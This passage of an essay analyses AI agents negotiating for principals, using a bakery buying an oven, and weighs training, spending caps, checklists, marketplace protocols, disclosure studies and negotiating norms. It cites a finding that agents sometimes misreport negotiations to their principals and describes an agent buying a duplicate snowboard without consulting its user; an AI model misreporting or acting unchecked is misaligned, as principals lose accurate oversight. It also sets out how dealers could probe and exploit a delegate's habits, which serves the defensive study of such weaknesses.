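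The dealer can also use training. In the price settings, the seller's score is one minus the buyer's as long as the price stays within the range, so the same method can train a seller to take back what the buyer gained. Another experiment by Hua and colleagues suggests that such a seller should learn to predict the buyer's moves. They trained models to infer the other side's preferences and to predict its next move. Models that predicted moves more accurately also negotiated better, while accuracy about preferences showed little relation to results. This is only a correlation, but it supports the view that a delegate's habits are more useful to a counterparty than its principal's preferences.

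A developer could train the delegate against opponents that are themselves learning to beat it. The aim would be a policy that no opposing strategy does well against, which could be fixed and widely known without harming anyone who uses it. Hua and colleagues report no test against an opponent trained to beat their model. *Profit is the Red Team* still provides the closest evidence, a preliminary result in which agents with defensive notes in their prompts usually withstood a retrained opponent.

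A large company could train its own small model and keep it private, so a dealer would have no copy to rehearse against and would have to learn how it behaves from live negotiations. This doesn't protect a bakery whose provider rents the same trained model to everyone.

### Fixed limits

Software outside the model can block any contract above $20,000, even if the dealer has persuaded the delegate to accept it. Liu found that a check of this kind prevented nearly all unauthorized agreements. But such a check doesn't keep the limit secret. In the Project Deal conversation that Anthropic published, the agent that bought the old folding bike said in its first message that it had up to $100 to spend. A hard cap at $100 would not have saved the agent's principal any money.

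A price cap also ignores the other terms. First-year repairs on the less reliable oven cost $1,000 on average. If the owner would pay up to $20,000 with repairs covered, her limit should fall to $19,500 when she and the dealer split the bills and to $19,000 when she pays them all. These limits only stop deals that are worse than no deal. At a price of $18,000, the dealer can still get a clause that splits repairs and save an average of $500, because the price is well below the $19,500 limit. The delegate has to compare offers by their total cost, counting $18,000 without repair cover as $19,000.

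### A checklist for the oven

The owner could also give the software a checklist of terms that the contract must settle before anyone signs. It might include delivery, installation, removal of the old oven, first-year repairs and what happens to her deposit if the dealer goes bankrupt. The dealer then can't profit by leaving repairs out of the contract, no matter how the software would have handled a breakdown.

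Each entry on the list needs an acceptable answer and a price for departing from it, such as "dealer pays, or $1,000 off". If the list only required the contract to mention repairs, a clause that makes the bakery pay for everything would satisfy it. The dealer could propose that clause and let the delegate bargain it down to an even split, which again saves the dealer $500. In the catering experiment, the clauses that agents wrote on request did little to make the contracts more complete.

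A checklist also causes delays and loses some deals. Suppose each required term has a 1% chance of ending the talks, and the bakery gains $2,000 from a completed sale. Each term costs the bakery about $20 in lost deals. If settling each term takes half a day, and every day without the new oven costs $40, the delay adds another $20. A list of ten terms would lose nearly 10% of deals and cost the bakery about $390 in all.

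A provider shouldn't list every subject it can think of, because some entries may cost more than they save. In a made-up example, each entry costs $40. The repair entry is worth including if more than 8% of dealers would otherwise leave repairs out and gain $500 by doing so. If removing the old oven costs $120 and the delegate would split the bill, an entry for removal saves at most $60, so it is worth including only if more than two-thirds of dealers would otherwise omit the subject.

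Fixed rules are also easier for a counterparty to learn than habits. A dealer might need 30 rehearsals to learn that a model usually splits repair bills. The dealer can learn the checklist by sending the live delegate a draft that contains only a price. If the delegate replies with every missing term, the dealer knows the whole list after one message and can look for profitable terms it doesn't cover, such as an annual fee for the oven's software. The delegate could reveal less by raising one missing term at a time, but that would slow the talks further.

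### Asking about everything else

The owner can protect herself against some unlisted terms by having the software send them to her. If the dealer's draft includes a clause on software fees that matches nothing on her list, the software holds the contract until she replies. But if nobody mentions software fees, the software has no clause to detect, and the delegate has to notice the omission itself.

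A general clause could cover omissions too, for example by making the dealer pay any first-year cost that the contract doesn't assign. This penalty default would give the dealer a reason to mention every cost it knows about. But some dealers would charge for the open-ended risk, and others would refuse to sign.

In Project Deal, an agent that traded without consulting anyone bought a participant the same snowboard he already owned. A quick question to him could have prevented this. Anthropic says it doesn't think anyone should deploy agents this way outside an experiment. In the oven case, the software should send the owner the clause itself, because Pan and colleagues found that agents sometimes misreport negotiations to their principals. It should also ask sparingly, because if a dealer fills a draft with trivial clauses, the owner may approve the tenth without reading it.

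### Rules for messages and prices

Unlike a single bakery, a marketplace can impose requirements on both sides. Many agents already communicate through Agent2Agent, a standard Google introduced that lets agents find each other, hand over tasks and negotiate. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that the standard governs how agents exchange messages but doesn't ensure that the deals are efficient or hard to manipulate. They added formal rules for bargaining and auctions, with software that checks each message before the other agent receives it.

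Two models each bargained in 30 trials per condition. Without a structured protocol, one model reached agreement in about 97% of trials and the other in about 93%. With a structured protocol, both always reached agreement. The improvement is about three negotiations in 60, so it could be chance. The message checks also made outcomes less variable for both models. When three agents tried to divide goods fairly, the success rate was only 4.2%.

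A message can follow all the rules and still contain a bad offer. The checks stop an agent from bargaining out of turn or accepting an offer that nobody made, but they don't stop it from splitting the difference with an extreme opening offer. A marketplace could also reject any oven listing that doesn't say who pays for repairs. This would work better than one bakery's checklist, because a dealer couldn't avoid the question by selling to someone else. The dealer could still look for an advantage in terms that the marketplace doesn't require listings to include.

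When dealers compete on price, some auction rules remove any benefit from predicting what the others will ask. Suppose three dealers submit sealed offers to supply the oven, and the dealer with the lowest offer wins but is paid the second-lowest price. If their costs are $16,000, $17,000 and $17,500 and each asks for its cost, the first dealer wins and gets $17,000. No dealer can do better by asking for more or less than its cost, whatever the others ask. The same action is best against every default, so *V* in the earlier formula is zero.

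Albayaydh and Zhao tested whether language models follow this logic in an auction where bidding one's true value is the best strategy. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other did so only once, though its bids were usually close. A model that misses the best bid may lose money, but its rivals can't gain by predicting the mistake, because their own best bids don't change.

This protection covers only the price, and it works only if several dealers are interested. The bakery also has to set the other terms before the auction. Otherwise, a dealer who knows that the delegate splits repair bills can submit a lower offer, win the sale and recover the discount when an oven fails.

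### How much should each side know?

A marketplace also decides what to tell the agents about each other. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested three levels of disclosure with ten language models, each negotiating with copies of itself. At the lowest level, agents knew only their own values. At the middle level, they also got a rough idea of the other side's position, such as which goods it preferred or whether a profitable deal existed. At the highest, they saw the other side's exact values.

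The effect of exact values depended on the model. When agents traded two kinds of goods, having exact rather than rough information reduced the total gains of GPT-6 Sol agents from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised those of Claude Sonnet 5 agents from 72% to 86%. With exact information, several models made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total gain.

Exact information did the most damage in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Each trader submitted one price, the rules matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. Total gains fell from 95% to 64% of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7. Sellers who could see how much buyers were willing to pay had a reason to ask for more, and too many asks exceeded the bids.

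The midpoint rule requires everyone to split the difference, the habit that makes a delegate easy to anchor. In a marketplace with this rule, dealers could exploit that habit even if developers had trained every delegate to avoid it.

In bargaining over a single item, Erdogan and colleagues scored each outcome as

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²,

where *v* is the buyer's value, *c* the seller's cost and *p* the price. An even split scores 1 and a failed negotiation scores 0. With six messages, exact information raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. An average of 0.17 could mean that one side kept about 96% of the gains in every deal, or that most talks failed. The study attributes the drop at least partly to less balanced deals.

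These results support telling agents that a deal is possible without revealing anyone's limit. The bakery and the dealer could each give the marketplace their limits in confidence and learn only whether the two overlap. But the dealer could abuse this by submitting a series of false minimums to find the owner's limit. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to allow only one submission per sale. This problem didn't arise in the experiment, because the researchers supplied the true values. They also disclosed what each side valued, not how its agent usually behaves, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from publishing an agent's defaults.

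### Who can impose the rules?

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the agents share. One organization may control every agent, several may operate under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. Organizations control fewer of the risks as they move from a closed system toward the open internet. Reid and colleagues advise organizations to identify where their system falls, choose controls that fit, decide whether to deploy at all, and recognize which risks they can't control alone. They make no policy recommendations to governments, but they identify risks that nobody can currently address.

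Under this scheme, the bakery can adopt a checklist without anyone's permission, but requiring a repair entry in every listing takes agreement among the marketplace's members. On the open internet, the bakery can only use its own controls or refuse to deal. The framework focuses on interactions between agents, so it helps less against a human dealer who has studied the bakery's agent.

### How hard should a developer make its agents bargain?

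In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, the company is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. The Financial Times cited two unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment, as Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* notes. Anthropic itself had written in April, in the Project Deal report, that policy and legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet".

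SocialRL gives most weight to loyalty. It rewards the model for its principal's result, and in the price settings every dollar the principal gains comes from the other side. An owner who hires an agent to buy an oven can reasonably object if it gives the dealer $500 out of fairness. But SocialRL doesn't always push for the largest possible share. In three of its settings, the score rises fastest around a fair and efficient agreement, so the last few points earn the model less reward. Developers decide how hard their agents bargain partly by choosing the shape of this reward curve.

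Anthropic's book-swap experiment suggests that ruthlessness may gain a principal little. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also see that everyone got a book they liked. According to Realtid, the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus improved results six times as much. But a book swap among colleagues is a mild test, and a dealer who has prepared for a cooperative agent could probably take more from it than another employee's agent did.

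Developers may still feel pressure to make their agents tougher. Suppose a sale creates $4,000 of gains. Two moderate agents agree 95% of the time and split the gains equally, for an average of $1,900 each. When a tough agent faces a moderate one, they agree 90% of the time, and the tough agent gets $2,500 of the gains and the moderate one $1,500, for averages of $2,250 and $1,350. Two tough agents split the gains equally but agree only 70% of the time, for an average of $1,400 each. Each developer does better for its own customers by choosing a tough agent, whatever the other developer chooses, but both sets of customers would be better off if both developers chose moderate agents.

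Given these numbers, no developer wants to soften its agents alone, which is an argument for a shared norm. But anyone who reads the norm can predict what the agents will do, and human dealers don't have to follow it. If the norm is to settle near the middle, a dealer will open at $24,000 to raise the midpoint. A norm about conduct is harder to exploit. The bakery's delegate can refuse to lie about rival quotes and still refuse to pay more than $18,000. If it had to aim for a fair price instead, it would need to know the dealer's costs, which the dealer can misstate.

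The company is also reportedly considering how often agents should consult their users and how suspicious they should be of other agents. Another idea is a signed document that confirms the agent's instructions and the rules it must follow. This could make a commitment believable, as Schelling's bet did for the house buyer. If the owner has signed a limit of $17,000 and can't easily change it, the dealer has less reason to hope that arguing will move her delegate. But if the document shows the $20,000 she would really pay, the dealer will ask for $20,000. The document should therefore prove that the delegate may buy an oven for her without showing how much it may spend, unless she wants the dealer to see the limit.
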